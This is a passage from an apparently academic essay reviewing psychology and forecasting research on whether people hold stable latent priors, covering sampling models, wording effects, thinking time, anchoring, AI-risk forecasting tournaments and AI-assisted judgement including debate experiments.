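| Mental samples | Average answer if P(A) is 90% | Average answer if P(A) is 10% | Excess of two parts over the whole |
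|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 25 points |
| 8 | 82% | 18% | 10 points |
| 98 | 89% | 11% | 1 point |

So the model predicts that the answers for a claim and its negation will add up to 100% on average, as they should, because the pull towards 50% raises one by as much as it lowers the other. But the answers for the parts of an event will add up to more than the answer for the whole event, because each part gets its own upward pull. If people draw fewer samples for more complicated events, the model can also explain why they sometimes rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. For example, if the underlying probabilities are 10% for A and 8% for "A and B", eight samples for A give an average answer of 18%, and two samples for "A and B" give 29%.

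On this account a latent prior exists, and a person would report it accurately if they could draw unlimited samples. The average of their answers isn't enough to identify it. With β = 1, an average of 70% could come from an underlying 90% and two samples, or from an underlying 70% and thousands of samples. The spread of repeated answers would help to separate these cases, because a person with two samples can only say 25%, 50% or 75%, while a person with thousands would say about 70% every time. This spread is hard to measure because people remember their earlier answers.

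In the sampler model, the question affects how many samples a person draws but not the underlying probability. Evidence against this assumption would include average estimates for a claim and its negation that add up to far from 100%, or a change of wording that shifts the answers in a way no number of samples could produce.

### What a change of wording does

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) contains much of the evidence on how a question's wording affects the probabilities people give. They asked Stanford undergraduates about the causes of deaths in the United States. The students gave natural causes an average probability of 58%. When the question divided natural causes into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. They also cite an earlier study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein of reasons why a car might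 not start. The probability given to causes other than the battery, fuel system or engine rose from 22% to 44% when the question split these into specific faults.

Their explanation is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. Each description has a degree of support, written s, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

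$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Splitting a description into parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes those possibilities more vivid, so the total support for the parts is at least as great as the support for the whole. "Natural causes" and "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" cover the same deaths but can have different support, and neither resulting probability is a better measure of what the student believed beforehand.

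The Bayesian sampler can account for the figure on natural causes while keeping the latent prior. With β = 1 and about eleven samples, it predicts that estimates for the three parts will add up to 15 points more than the estimate for the whole, which is the gap that Tversky and Koehler found. It is harder to explain this way why unpacking can also lower a probability, as Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues showed in 2004. People judged death from disease less probable when the question described it as death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease. Each judgement was about a single event, so there were no separate estimates to add up. The unusual examples seem to have drawn people's attention away from the common diseases.

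In *Where Do Hypotheses Come From?* (2017), Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman proposed a model that preserves the latent prior. The wording of a question determines where mental sampling begins, and each sample tends to resemble the one before. A person who starts from cirrhosis therefore considers uncommon diseases for a while before reaching heart attacks. With enough samples, every wording would lead to the same answer. The latent prior is the limit of this process, so whether the model is right depends on what happens when people get more time to think.

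The choice of categories affects the answer even when the question names no examples. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen proposed that people start by giving every category on the form equal probability and then adjust too little. Suppose someone would give an event a 10% probability if they used everything they know, but they adjust only halfway to that figure. With two categories on the form, they start at 50% and stop at 30%, while with five they start at 20% and stop at 15%. Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found this bias for both separate events and continuous quantities, including among experts in decision analysis. People who knew more about the subject showed less bias, which suggests that the form has the most influence when people know the least.

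Two wordings of a question about artificial intelligence can draw very different forecasts from the same group of experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 wave of AI Impacts' recurring survey, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences took part. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, defined as the point when, for every occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

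| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation by the same time or soon after. But the researchers put the second milestone 69 years after the first. The gap was larger in the previous year's survey, which put the milestones at 2060 and 2164. The form of the answer also mattered. Researchers who named the year by which an event would have a given probability tended to give earlier forecasts than those who gave a probability for a fixed year.

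The survey assigned the two milestones to different people at random, so no individual researcher contradicted themselves. But chance can't explain a 69-year gap between groups this large, so the same people would very probably have answered differently if asked the other question. Those who estimated full automation, unlike the others, first considered particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then tried to name one that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well choose a later date than someone who has thought about "tasks" in general.

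The gap is so large that it helps to say each researcher had a single latent belief, which one of the questions distorted, only if one can also say which question distorted it. Averaging the two dates gives about 2081, which neither group proposed.

### Cakes, films and pharaohs

The situation is quite different for everyday quantities. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked undergraduates for predictions rather than probabilities, such as how long a cake would need to bake in total if it had already been in the oven for a certain time, or how much money a film would make in total if it had taken a certain amount so far. They then worked out which priors would explain the answers.

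Suppose you come across something after it has lasted a time t, and you are equally likely to come across it at any point in its total duration T. The likelihood of seeing t is then 1/T for every T longer than t, and the posterior is

$$P(T \mid t) \propto \frac{P(T)}{T} \quad \text{for } T > t$$

The best guess depends heavily on the prior P(T). Human life spans cluster around an average, so the best guess for a man of 20 or 40 is a life of ordinary length. Film takings have no typical size. Many films take little and a few take a huge amount, roughly following a power law in which P(T) is proportional to $T^{-\gamma}$. For such a prior, the best guess is the posterior median, which is the film's takings so far, t, multiplied by a constant, $2^{1/\gamma}$.

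For most of the quantities, the students' typical predictions were close to those of a Bayesian who knew the real statistics. They overestimated how long pharaohs reigned, but their predictions fitted a prior with the correct general shape and too high an average. This looks like good evidence that people have usable priors about such things, including some they have probably never put into words.

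However, the predictions that fitted so well were summaries of many students' answers. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected in 2008 that a group's combined guesses can reflect a distribution that no member knows. If each student remembers only two films, individual guesses will be poor, but different students remember different films, so their combined guesses will reflect the whole range. Mozer and colleagues showed that two remembered instances per person were enough to reproduce the group's accuracy. The variation between students' answers also fitted this explanation better than the idea that every student had a full prior.

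Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish tried to settle this in *The Wisdom of Individuals* (2009) using iterated learning, in which a person's answer to one question determines the next. Suppose someone predicts that a film will take $100 million in total. The experimenter picks a random amount below $100 million and later asks the same person to predict the total for a film that has taken that much so far. The new prediction sets the range for the next question, and so on.

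If the person answers each time by drawing at random from their posterior, this chain of answers gradually takes on the shape of their prior. To see why, suppose that the current answer T already has the distribution of the prior. The experimenter picks t given T, and the person then picks a new answer T′ given t. The distribution of the new answer is

$$\sum_t P(T' \mid t) \sum_T P(t \mid T)\,P(T) = \sum_t P(T' \mid t)\,P(t) = P(T')$$

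which is the prior again. Under mild conditions, chains that begin elsewhere move towards it. Someone who remembers only a few films would behave differently. In the model of Mozer and colleagues, a person answers with the smallest remembered case that exceeds the amount in the question. The experimenter always picks an amount below the last answer, so the next answer can be the same or lower but never higher, and the chain sinks to the smallest film the person remembers. The chains in the experiment didn't fit that model. Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that individuals do have fairly detailed knowledge of these distributions.

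This answers the objection about crowds better than any average could, but it assumes that people's answers are random draws from a posterior. A person who always gave the middle of their posterior would produce a chain that doesn't match their prior. Still, the case for a latent prior is strong for cakes and films, because people have met many examples and often found out how they ended, and because different methods lead to similar results.

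None of this holds for the date at which machines will be able to do every job. No one has seen such a transition, so people must build an answer from analogies and arguments, and which ones come to mind depends partly on the question. This contrast fits Fox and Clemen's finding that categories influence people's estimates less when they know more about the subject. The kind of background text Christiano has in mind would probably contain claims of both sorts, such as how long building projects usually take and what would happen to wages in an economy unlike any so far. A labeller may have a stable prior about the building projects and nothing comparable about the wages.

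### Does the stated number drive the choice?

Philosophers and economists have long connected belief with action. On this approach, a stated probability is a person's real belief if the person also acts on it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turned this idea into a test for language models making medical diagnoses. In one conversation they gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They knew whether each patient had the disease but did not tell the model.

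The test has two conditions. First, the stated probability should include all the relevant information the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of heart disease. If the patients it then diagnoses have the disease more often than the ones it clears, its decisions use information that the 30% leaves out. Second, as the stated risk rises, the model should shift towards actions that make more sense for a sick patient.

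Researchers can test both conditions without knowing how heavily the model weighs a missed diagnosis. This is an advantage over older methods, which usually have to assume something about what people want, such as that they prefer more money to less. Yamin and colleagues also prove that these two conditions are all one can test in this setting without such assumptions. If a model meets both, it behaves just as some nearly rational decision-maker who believes the stated numbers would.

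The study tested four model set-ups on four diagnostic tasks, with 200 patients per task and five repetitions. All sixteen combinations failed the condition about information. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability cut the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 16% for heart disease, but only 2% for fevers in children. Across the tasks, the average reduction was 15% for Llama 4 Scout, the smallest model, and 5% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. The models did better on the second condition. Their decisions clearly moved in the right direction with the stated probabilities in nine of the sixteen combinations and clearly violated the condition in only one.

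Yamin and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were also incoherent. A model's probability of disease often disagreed with the figure implied by its answers about subgroups of patients. This incoherence had little to do with how well the model did on the decision tests, so probabilities can guide a model's choices even when they break the laws of probability.

The test would be harder to run on people. A language model can start a fresh conversation with no memory of the last one, but a person who has just said "30%" may choose a treatment to match. Yamin and colleagues cite experiments in which asking people for their beliefs changed what they did next. A researcher could ask some people for probabilities and others for decisions, but that compares groups rather than each person's probability and decision, the same weakness Mozer and colleagues found in the research on everyday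 predictions. Waiting a month between the two questions would give people time to forget their answers, but also to learn or think more about the subject.

If these problems could be solved, a doctor who failed the condition about information would provide some evidence for a latent belief, since their choices would reveal knowledge missing from the stated number. Passing would show that the number is a good summary of what guides the doctor's decisions, at least under the conditions of the test, but not that it existed before the question. A doctor who builds the same probability from the same knowledge on both occasions would pass as easily as one who had it all along. Yamin and colleagues are similarly cautious about their models, and describe a pass as closer to failing to refute the stated belief than to proving it.

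The test also needs many similar cases with known outcomes, so that researchers can check whether decisions carry information that the stated probabilities lack. Doctors have such cases, but a labeller judging whether a theory of economic growth is plausible does not, because there is only one economy and the theory is supposed to predict its future.

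## How far do beliefs move with more thinking time, and do they settle?

If the wording of a question only changes where a person starts thinking, as Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman proposed, then answers that start far apart should meet once people have had enough time. If people build a new belief for each question, the answers need not meet. Experiments on thinking time can help decide between these accounts, but many of them mix changes caused by longer thought about what a person already knows, including things they have to recall, with changes caused by new information. Only changes from longer thought make a person's prior depend on reflection.

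### Quick answers and second thoughts

Psychologists often study how people reconsider by asking them for an immediate answer, then showing them the same question again with no time limit. According to the traditional theory, people answer first by intuition and sometimes correct themselves when they think more slowly. If so, people who get a trick question right should mostly do so on the second attempt.

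Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, tested this in four online experiments with 419 people in total. In one task, people learned that a group contained 995 engineers and 5 boxers and that one member was strong, then said whether that member was more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers favour an engineer. The other task used arguments whose conclusions sounded true but did not follow, or sounded false but did follow. Some people had only 3 seconds for their first answer, some had to hold a pattern of dots in memory while answering, and some had both constraints.

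| | Engineers and boxers | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 30% | 42% |
| Wrong both times | 57% | 48% |
| Wrong, then right | 10% | 6% |
| Right, then wrong | 3% | 4% |

People changed their answers only about one time in eight on the first task and one time in ten on the second. Most of those who ended with the right answer had given it immediately. People were very confident in the answers they kept, whether right or wrong, and less confident in the ones they later changed. These beliefs look settled if the test is whether people give the same answer when asked again, but in about half of the trials people began and ended with the same mistake.

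A choice between two answers can also hide large shifts in belief. Someone whose confidence in "engineer" rises from 10% to 45% will say "boxer" both times.

Reconsidering had a clearer effect on beliefs about the news. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, showed each of about 1,000 people 16 political headlines from social media, half of them false. Roughly 600 judged each headline within 7 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, then judged it again with no time limit and no dots to remember. After reconsidering, they believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones as before. The fitted model's coefficients imply that the odds of believing a false headline fell by about a third. If 30% of people believed a false headline at first, about 23% would still believe it after reconsidering. The size of the correction didn't depend on whether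 the headline suited the person's politics.

The remaining 400 or so people judged each headline only once, with as much time as they liked. For headlines that suited their politics, they agreed with the final answers of people who had first answered quickly. For headlines that went against their politics, the people who had first answered quickly ended up believing more of the false ones and fewer of the true ones. Bago and colleagues found a similar carry-over from the quick answer with politically neutral headlines. So unlimited time isn't enough to settle a belief, because an answer given a few seconds earlier can still make the final one less accurate.

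Even here, the extra time may have brought new information. The 7-second limit was the average time another group needed to read a headline, so slower readers may not have finished before they had to answer. Participants working at home could also, in principle, have looked up a headline.

More thinking does not always bring people's views closer together. In Bago, Rand and Pennycook's *Reasoning about climate change* (2023), Americans rated arguments for and against human-caused global warming. One group had 28 seconds to respond while remembering a pattern of dots, and the other had no constraints. The unconstrained group's ratings matched their existing beliefs about the climate more closely. When the analysis controlled for those beliefs, extra thinking did not increase the effect of party loyalty on the ratings.

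This can be reasonable, because when an argument contradicts most of what someone knows, an unreliable source is often the best explanation. But if two people begin with different beliefs about the climate, this kind of reflection will make each of them more consistent and leave them further apart. In the first of the two studies, though, people stated their "prior" beliefs after reading all the arguments, so the arguments may already have influenced those beliefs.

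### Anchors, habits and the price of a minute

A first answer influences later ones in a way that resembles anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay near a number that a person has just considered. *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) explains anchoring as thinking that stops early. In its model, a person starts at the anchor, considers a nearby value, usually moves there if it fits better with what they know, and then repeats the process. Every step takes time, and later steps remove less error than earlier ones. A sensible person therefore stops when another step is no longer worth the time, which happens before the anchor's influence has disappeared.

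Suppose, for example, that unlimited thought would lead a person to an estimate of 50%, and that each step of thinking moves them a fifth of the remaining way there. They treat the effort of a step as equivalent to some number of percentage points of error, and stop when the next step would reduce their error by less than that.

| Cost of a step | Steps taken | Answer after starting at 10% | Answer after starting at 90% |
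|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 4 | 34% | 66% |
| 1 point | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| ¼ point | 16 | 49% | 51% |

In this example, all the person's thinking leads towards a single belief, but what they report depends on the anchor and on the value of their time. A labeller paid by the item would stop sooner than one paid by the hour, so the pay scheme would affect the reported prior.

In companion experiments, Lieder and colleagues separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making mistakes. People moved further from the anchor when the penalty for mistakes was higher, and less far when the penalty for time was higher. This happened whether they came up with the anchor themselves or the experimenter supplied it.

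If early stopping is the whole explanation, one can start some people low and others high, give both groups more time, and take the point where their answers meet. But in 1997 Strack and Mussweiler proposed that considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it. Someone who has just considered whether a journey takes more than ten hours will think of delays and long distances. If they are right, the anchor affects the evidence a person reasons from as well as the starting point, and more reasoning from the same one-sided evidence may never remove its influence. The experiments on costs show that people adjust further when they have more to gain from it, but not that people who started from opposite ends would eventually agree about a question as open as the future of wages.

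If longer thinking takes people away from where they started, one might suppose that the fastest answer is the prior. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, provide some support for this. Thirty people solved puzzles by choosing black or white for each of three circles. Every puzzle had one right answer among eight, and some answers were right more often than others. After practising with 10 seconds per puzzle, people had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, and did not know in advance which it would be. Their choices closely followed the model

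$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y)\, e^{\beta U_x(y)}}{\text{constant}}$$

P(y) is the probability of choosing answer y before taking in the puzzle. U_x(y) measures how good y seems as an answer to puzzle x, and β represents how much thinking the person has been able to do. When β is zero, people choose by habit. As β grows, they increasingly choose the answer that fits the puzzle. The equation has the same form as Bayes' rule, with thinking in place of evidence. A version without P(y) fitted the choices noticeably worse, so under time pressure people fell back on what had usually been right before.

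Ortega and Stocker also found that β grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, so each doubling of the time multiplies the odds between two answers by the same factor. Suppose that the odds from habit alone are 4 to 1 for a wrong answer over the right one, and that the first 1.25 seconds and each doubling after that multiply the odds in favour of the right answer by 4. A person choosing between these two answers would be right 50% of the time after 1.25 seconds, 80% after 2.5 seconds and 94% after 5 seconds, so the second doubling would add less than half as many percentage points as the first.

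However, the "prior" in this model is the same for every puzzle, because it describes what people would choose before they had taken in the puzzle. A labeller who relied on a prior like this would find every background text equally plausible, including the one that identifies huskies by white pixels. Christiano's scheme needs a belief that the labeller forms after understanding the text but before learning from D, and the model doesn't specify when understanding is complete. For most participants, it predicts that choices would become perfect with unlimited time, but each of these puzzles had a right answer that anyone could check.

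People also seem to prefer slower answers in principle. In the first nine studies in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning*, participants consistently rated deliberation above intuition. Most people would probably stand behind their considered answer rather than their fast one, so the fast answer is a poor candidate for the prior they endorse.

### Making a prior noisy on purpose

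Some experiments control how precise a prior is by controlling how much people see. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) showed 118 people at a Californian university grids of 100 black and white squares. Each white square represented a successful project, and a computer would pick one square at random, so the correct prior for success was the share of white squares. People saw some grids for a quarter of a second and others for up to 30 seconds, long enough to count the squares. These conditions differ mostly in information, since people can't count squares they no longer see.

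After a quick look, individual estimates were often far off, but their averages were surprisingly accurate. The average estimate was 41% when there were 40 white squares and 74% when there were 70. The longer look removed most of each person's error. People were also much too confident in their quick estimates, so their confidence was a poor guide to how noisy the prior was.

In theory, this kind of noise should have no effect on the average posterior. Suppose someone thinks the grid had either 60 or 80 white squares, with equal probability, which gives them an average prior of 70%. A test that is right 80% of the time then reports that the project failed. Taking the 60% prior, the posterior for success is 27%, and taking the 80% prior it is 50%. But a report of failure is more likely if the grid had 60 white squares than if it had 80, by 44% to 32%, so the 27% deserves more weight. The weighted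 average is

$$\frac{0.44 \times 0.273 + 0.32 \times 0.50}{0.44 + 0.32} = 0.37$$

A person who was certain that the grid had 70 white squares would also end at 37%.

With a clearer view of the grid, participants instead relied more on their prior and less on the test, although the test was exactly as reliable as before. Chan and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to each. Under those weights, a person who starts at 70% and learns that the test reported failure would fall to about 55% after a quick look at the grid and only to about 60% after a long one, and both figures are too high. After a long look, about a third of participants never changed their estimates in response to the test. Everyone did the quick looks first, so some of this may reflect fatigue or habit.

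Labellers in Christiano's scheme couldn't make this mistake, because they don't combine the prior with the data themselves. But the noise would still enter through Prior(Z). Averaging over many labellers would reduce the noise, as it did for the grids, if hurried labellers are as likely to overestimate a text's plausibility as to underestimate it.

### Asking the same person twice

Averaging guesses from one person also improves accuracy. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as a guess from somebody else,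 and one made three weeks later about a third as much.

Some improvement is a matter of arithmetic. If the true value is T and the two guesses are x and y, then

$$\frac{(x-T)^2 + (y-T)^2}{2} - \left(\frac{x+y}{2} - T\right)^2 = \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

The left-hand side is how much averaging reduces the expected squared error, compared with picking one of the two guesses at random. The right-hand side depends only on the gap between the guesses. If the truth is 35, guesses of 40 and 60 have squared errors of 25 and 625, so picking one at random gives an expected squared error of 325. The average of the guesses, 50, has a squared error of 225. The reduction is 100, which is a quarter of the squared gap of 20.

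So the gain over a typical guess measures how far people move when asked again. It would be zero if each person gave the same stored number both times, and it grew when people had three weeks to forget their first answer. But the average won't always beat the first guess. In the example it does much worse, because the first guess happened to be good. In Vul and Pashler's data the average did beat the first guess, so the second guess must have added something missing from the first.

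Their explanation, that a second guess is another mental sample rather than the result of further thinking, fits the Bayesian sampler. Second guesses were slightly less accurate on their own than first ones, which supports this explanation. However, the instruction to give a different guess must have increased the movement, and some people may have come across relevant facts during the three weeks. Few people hear much about airport statistics in that time, so forgetting probably explains more than new facts do.

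In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009), people estimated the dates of historical events twice. Before the second estimate, some had to assume that their first was wrong and think of reasons why, then base the new estimate on those reasons. Averaging their two estimates improved accuracy by about 4%, while people who simply estimated again gained almost nothing from averaging. Nobody received new facts between estimates, so the instruction seems to have made people use knowledge they had ignored the first time.

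Together, these studies suggest that a single report contains at least two kinds of error. One would vary if the person were asked again next month, and averaging repeated answers can reduce it. The other comes from considerations that the person knows about but hasn't thought of, and repeating the question does little to reduce it. A labeller who says that a background text has a 10% chance of being right might have said 7% or 15% on another day. If then told to look for reasons why 10% was wrong, they might settle around 25%. Averaging their answers over many days would remove most of the daily variation, but the result could still reflect only their unprompted opinion.

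### Eighty hours of argument

The best evidence on questions that people argue about for months comes from forecasting. In the summer of 2022, researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts, most of whom studied particular risks such as AI or nuclear war. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, first within their own group and later in mixed teams. The organisers paid them for persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts. Karger et al. (2023) report that after months of discussion, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as high.

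One explanation was that the participants hadn't engaged properly with one another's arguments. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up that the institute ran in April and May 2023 to test this. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned that it would. For eight weeks they read background material, talked online and on video calls, and tried to identify events before 2030 that would change their minds.

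| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' odds at the start and about 210 times at the end. On a logarithmic scale, which Christiano's score uses, the gap shrank by only 8%.

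Some of this small movement might have occurred without any discussion. The organisers chose people because their estimates were far apart. If people's reports vary from one occasion to the next, a group chosen for high estimates will include some who happened to answer unusually high that day, so the group's estimates will tend to fall when they are asked again. For the same reason, the estimates of a group chosen for low ones will tend to rise. The medians moved in these directions, and many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project. New information was also available, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 only weeks earlier.

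Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between the groups to different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. Each is a reasonable way to choose a precedent for something without close precedents, and the groups had not settled which was better after eighty hours of argument. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they stayed so far apart, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed that very capable AI was likely, and both gave a probability of about 90% to AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

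The size of the disagreement also depended on the question. When the forecasters looked at the next thousand years and counted outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the median estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. They disagreed far more about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

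Future evidence may not close the gap quickly either. The groups expected one of the best indicators they found, which will be known by 2030, to close only about 5% of it. Both groups would also give a lot of weight to whether their own peers changed their minds. This may be sensible, because a well-informed colleague's change of mind is evidence, but it also means that people's estimates can stay the same because everyone is waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

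Within each group, the estimates look fairly settled after the eight weeks. But the participants were experienced forecasters and specialists, and many had thought about AI risk long before the project began. The project therefore measured how much people with established opinions change their estimates after another few dozen hours of thought. A labeller seeing an unfamiliar economic model would have only just started thinking about it, and most of the movement may occur at that stage.

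### The experiment between a minute and a month

Experiments that hold information fixed usually last minutes, while those that last weeks or months let people read the news, talk to colleagues and learn about the subject. So there is very little evidence about the case that matters most for a considered prior, in which someone thinks about a hard question for a long time without getting new outside information.

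To test how far beliefs move and whether they settle, researchers could ask people a question such as what would happen to wages if machines could do most office work, and let them use only a file of documents on it. Half of the people would first see a low figure and half a high one. Separate groups would then report a probability after a minute, an hour, a day or two weeks of work. Because each person would answer only once, an early answer could not influence a later one, which is what happened with the headlines.

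If early stopping is the main source of the difference, the answers of people who saw low and high figures should converge with more hours of thinking. If the first figure changes which considerations people look for, part of the difference should remain. The researchers would also have to compare how much answers vary between people with how much one person's repeated answers vary. A group average might stay at 40% while individuals have firmly settled at 5% and 75%.

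Such an experiment would take a lot of participants' time. Suppose individual answers typically fall about 20 percentage points from the average. The researchers would then need about 800 people in each group to measure the remaining difference between the low and high starts to within two points either way. If each person worked for the 80 hours that the median sceptic spent on AI risk, that one comparison would take 128,000 hours.

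## How far do tools and advisers change the belief a person reports?

In Christiano's scheme, the people who judge a background text may have help from AI systems. A few minutes of this help can change the probability a person states more than a long time spent thinking without it. Whether the new probability is still the person's own depends on the kind of help they had.

The plumber who thought there was a 20% chance that a boiler had a leaking valve might give a different figure after using an assistant. The assistant could supply a fact, such as that the manufacturer recalled this type of valve last month. It could also work out what follows from the plumber's existing beliefs. If the plumber thinks that half of such boilers are old, and that 40% of the old ones and 10% of the newer ones have leaking valves, those beliefs imply 25%. Or the assistant could steer the plumber's attention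 by asking only about past jobs in which the valve was to blame. The plumber might remember five of them and say 35%, having learned nothing new. Questions about jobs in which the valve was fine might have led the plumber to say 10%.

Of these kinds of help, only working out the consequences of a person's beliefs closely resembles further reflection on them. Steering also uses what the person already knows, but the assistant chooses which part they think about.

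One way to detect steering is to ask what the person would have believed if the adviser had argued for the opposite conclusion. If the person's final belief depends on which side the adviser took, the adviser did more than work out the consequences of what the person already believed.

### Better forecasts from a biased assistant

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities more than five weeks ahead, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023. They randomly gave each person one of three AI assistants. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo. One of these was told to imitate the habits of the best human forecasters, and the other was told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before. The third, used by the control group, ran on an older,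 weaker model and was told not to make forecasts.

The table shows errors in units of the control group's standard deviation, so lower numbers are better. One question, about how much computing the Bitcoin network does each second, produced such extreme answers that the researchers also analysed the results without it.

| | Control | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
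| Average person's error, all questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average person's error, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Error of the group's median forecast, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Both GPT-4 assistants made the average person more accurate, even though the overconfident one gave terrible advice. When the researchers asked the assistants directly, the careful one overestimated the number of arrivals by 20% and the overconfident one by 471%. But the overconfident assistant made the group's median forecast less accurate, at least when the Bitcoin question is left out.

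An assistant can reduce people's average error while making their median guess less accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the true value is 100 and three people working without useful advice guess 20, 100 and 400. Their average error is about 127, but their median is exactly right. An assistant that favours 150 might lead them to say 140, 150 and 160 instead, which removes the wild guesses but makes everyone guess too high. Their average error falls to 50, while the error of their median rises from 0 to 50.

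Collecting judgements from many labellers and averaging them can't remove an error that all the labellers got from the same assistant.

On the Bitcoin question, the assistant probably supplied a fact. The median forecast from people with the overconfident assistant was about 100,000 times higher than the medians in the other groups, and much closer to the truth. Schoenegger and colleagues aren't sure why, but suspect that some people in those groups confused the network's computing rate with the price of a bitcoin. Someone who learns that the answer is a different order of magnitude than they thought has learned something about the world.

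The experiment doesn't show how far any individual's belief moved, because nobody made a forecast before consulting the assistant. Participants also forecast quantities rather than probabilities, and every group had an assistant. The model is now almost three years old and had no internet access, so the size of the improvement is a poor guide to the effect of current assistants.

### Judges who hear both sides

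Debate between two AI systems is meant to limit steering, since each can expose the other's omissions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested it on 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed specific claims that scientific articles could confirm or refute, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter aerosols less well than surgical ones.

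Each judge answered "true" or "false" with a confidence from 0 to 100, took part in a three-round discussion, and then answered again. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In a consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64% | 71% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62% | 69% |
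| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63% | 56% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59% | 64% |

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points over the judges' own first answers in both camps. Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from practice and selection. The judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully.

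The sceptics were only two points less accurate than the other camp before the debates, and the gap was the same afterwards. Their general views about the pandemic seem to have had little effect on how often they were right about these particular claims.

The results show that debate helped both camps towards the truth, but they are only weak evidence that it brought their beliefs together, because camps with similar accuracy can still disagree. Two groups that are each right about 70% of the time could agree on nearly every claim or on as few as 40% of them. If the camps' mistakes were independent, debate would have raised the chance that a mainstream judge and a sceptic agreed about a claim from 53% to 58%.

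In consultancy, where judges hear from a single adviser, much of what they reported at the end depended on which side the consultant happened to take. Calculations from the published figures show that judges kept their first answer in 86% of sessions when the consultant agreed with it and 40% when the consultant disagreed. When mainstream judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they abandoned the right answer about 60% of the time.

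Consultancy, in which judges hear one adviser, also made their stated confidence less accurate. It raised their Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, from 0.27 to 0.34. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate lowered the score from 0.27 to 0.23.

Even after debates, judges changed their answers in about 26% of sessions. People in Bago and De Neys's experiments, who reconsidered alone, changed theirs at most half as often, although the tasks were very different. The debaters could quote scientific articles, news reports and misinformation, which the judges could not look up. So the judges were reacting to new information, or what looked like it, as well as thinking harder about what they already knew.

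### The same conversation in either direction

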